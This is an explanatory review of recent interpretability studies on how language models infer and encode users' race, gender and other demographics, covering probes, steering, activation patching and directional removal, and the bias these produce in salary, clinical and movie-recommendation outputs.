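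For Black users with interests stereotyped as Hispanic, Gemma's probe usually returned "Hispanic". Gemma itself assigned "Hispanic" the highest probability of any word in 59% of these conversations, so the probe's result was not just a shortcut. But when users asked questions that touched on race, 46% of Gemma's answers mentioned only Black people and 2% mentioned only Hispanic people. The sentence "I think the race of this user is" prompts a guess that may have little influence on the model's other responses.

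Gender stereotypes had more influence, raising the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only the stereotyped gender by 8 to 20 percentage points. The method counts explicit mentions, so it would miss subtler effects on either attribute. Stereotypes could also make Gemma less likely to repeat what it had been told. When asked directly, it gave the stated race of these Black users in only 18% of cases, down from 72% with neutral topics.

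Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the models back to the stated identity by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for that group in ten of the later layers. For every combination, the stated group became the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many combinations it did so in all conversations. The answers also mentioned the group more often. When the multiple was too large, the answer contained only the group's name, so adding the weights may work partly by making the name itself more likely.

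Steering towards "no information" worked badly for users who had stated no identity. It made the stereotyped group less probable for some attributes, but the answers generally mentioned that group more often. The probe had learned the "no information" class from short greetings, which may poorly represent a long conversation in which the user's identity is unknown.

### Ordinary conversations

Few people start a chat by stating their age or race. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on stated attributes also work on natural text. They trained one set of probes on 15,000 prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user, and another on the last token of real conversations and of prompts written to get around safety rules. The second set's labels were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions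 about the user, so these probes measure what the model infers, which may be false.

| Probes trained on | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| The model's inferences from natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The ranges cover three models, and each score is an average over 13 attributes, eight of which concern things like mood and intent instead of demographics. Even so, a probe that reads a stated attribute almost perfectly can be poor at reading an inferred one. This may also be why the probes trained on introductions worked so unevenly in long conversations.

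The true attributes of real users are even harder to read. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) trained probes at the last token in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 34,500 conversations from users who had reported their own demographics. In some later layers the probes beat the baselines, but the best F1 was only about 0.40 with all groups and 0.70 with two groups of equal size. English proficiency, which shows directly in how people write, was the easiest attribute to predict.

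The models' advice depended more on the topic of the conversation than on who the user was. Where the salary a model told users to ask for differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000. A probe that does well on such data may therefore have learned which topics each group tends to bring up.

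### Race in clinical notes

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared stated and implied race in sentences from hospital notes. They trained one probe on sentences that name the patient's race and another on sentences that only hint at it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. Both probes used final-layer activations averaged over all tokens. When a sentence names the patient's race, the average includes the race word, so the first probe can succeed just by detecting that word.

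To see what the probes had learned, they converted each probe's weights into vocabulary words:

| Group | Probe trained on stated race | Probe trained on hints |
|---|---|---|
| White | The Chinese character for "white" (Qwen2.5-7B) | Russia, Moscow, Putin |
| Asian | Asian, Asia, Taiwanese | Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia |
| Black | black, African | Haiti, Caribbean, Nigeria |

The "White" probe points to Russia because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the dataset. With notes from another hospital, it might have pointed to Poland or Italy.

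For Llama 3.1 8B, the link from Russia to "White" looks like a probe shortcut, which probably came from the probe's labels rather than from the model. When Hu and colleagues gave Llama the same hints and asked for the patient's race, it answered "Asian" for 395 of the 537 White patients. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B made only 36 and 21 errors in total, so in their case the link may well come from the models themselves.

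The researchers also reversed the effect of neurons associated with race and retested the models on notes they had misclassified. Neurons tied to explicit race words had the larger effect. Reversing them at the mildest strength corrected all of Qwen's wrong answers, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. But the models had only three races to choose from, so suppressing the word "Asian" can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing what the model has inferred about the patient.

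A model that invents a patient also has to give the patient a gender and race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used activation patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct as it wrote short case descriptions. Replacing the MLP activations of a single middle layer consistently changed the patient's gender. Information about race was spread over several tokens in the early and middle layers, and patching had only a limited effect on the patient's race. A probe at one token could therefore miss part of what the model encodes about race.

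### Some cues barely register

Researchers often treat names, dialects and earlier conversations as interchangeable ways to signal a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this without reading any activations. They asked three models to infer the user's race from prompts with different cues, with "Unknown" as an option. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue pointed to a Black user:

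| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | About 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The ranges for first names come from three different lists of names. A probe that detects race from earlier conversations would be detecting information that these models almost never state explicitly in their answers.

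A cue can change a model's advice even if the model doesn't infer the user's identity from it. OLMo never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, but its advice differed more between that dialect and standard English than the other two models' advice did. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, and the model may just be responding to that wording.

The type of cue also mattered more than the group it signaled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue changed a model's answers from prompt to prompt. These changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users signaled by the same type of cue, but only 0.66 when different types of cue signaled the same race. Researchers should therefore check that a probe trained on names also works on dialect and stated race before calling it a probe for race.

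### Measuring and removing a cue's effect

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared activations directly instead of training a probe. They wrote pairs of conversations that were the same except that one contained cues to race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Both ended by asking for five movie recommendations. Using the activation A at the final token of that request, they calculated

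s = ‖A(with cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They averaged s over layers that activation patching had shown to affect the output, then compared it with how much the cues changed the recommendations. Across five models, the correlation was as high as 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. This was the highest of 80 correlations, and many of the others were weak, especially where the cues hardly changed the recommendations. Because the researchers had chosen layers that affect the output, some correlation was also to be expected.

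Nobody had stated an identity, so s reflects the effect of cues. It measures how far the activation moved but not what the movement represents. The model may have inferred that the user is Black, or it may have stayed on the topic of Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

One of their results suggests that much of the difference is specific to each conversation. When a conversation contained two kinds of cues, they could largely reconstruct its activation difference from the differences each kind produced alone in the same scenario. The fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but fell to about 0.10 when they used single-cue differences from another scenario. If the cues mainly activated a general representation of a group, such as Black women, differences from another scenario should have worked nearly as well.

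They then averaged the differences for each attribute into one direction v of length 1 and changed the activations during generation:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along v, as a round of INLP does. The effects grew with α, and the main results use α = 5, which multiplies that component by −4 instead of removing it. A probe could still read anything encoded along v, with the sign reversed.

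At that strength, the share of recommended movies associated with the cued race fell by 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B when the conversations contained cues to race and age. A random direction had almost no effect. The method often reduced personalization more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, but it was not very selective. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 settings, but left the other attribute's content unchanged in only three of those.

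Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still detect the attribute afterwards. A good test would be to set α to 1 and retrain a probe on the altered activations, using conversations in which the user states one identity but talks about hobbies stereotyped for another. If the recommendations stop following the hobbies while the probe still returns the stated identity, the method has reduced the stereotype's influence without erasing what the user said.
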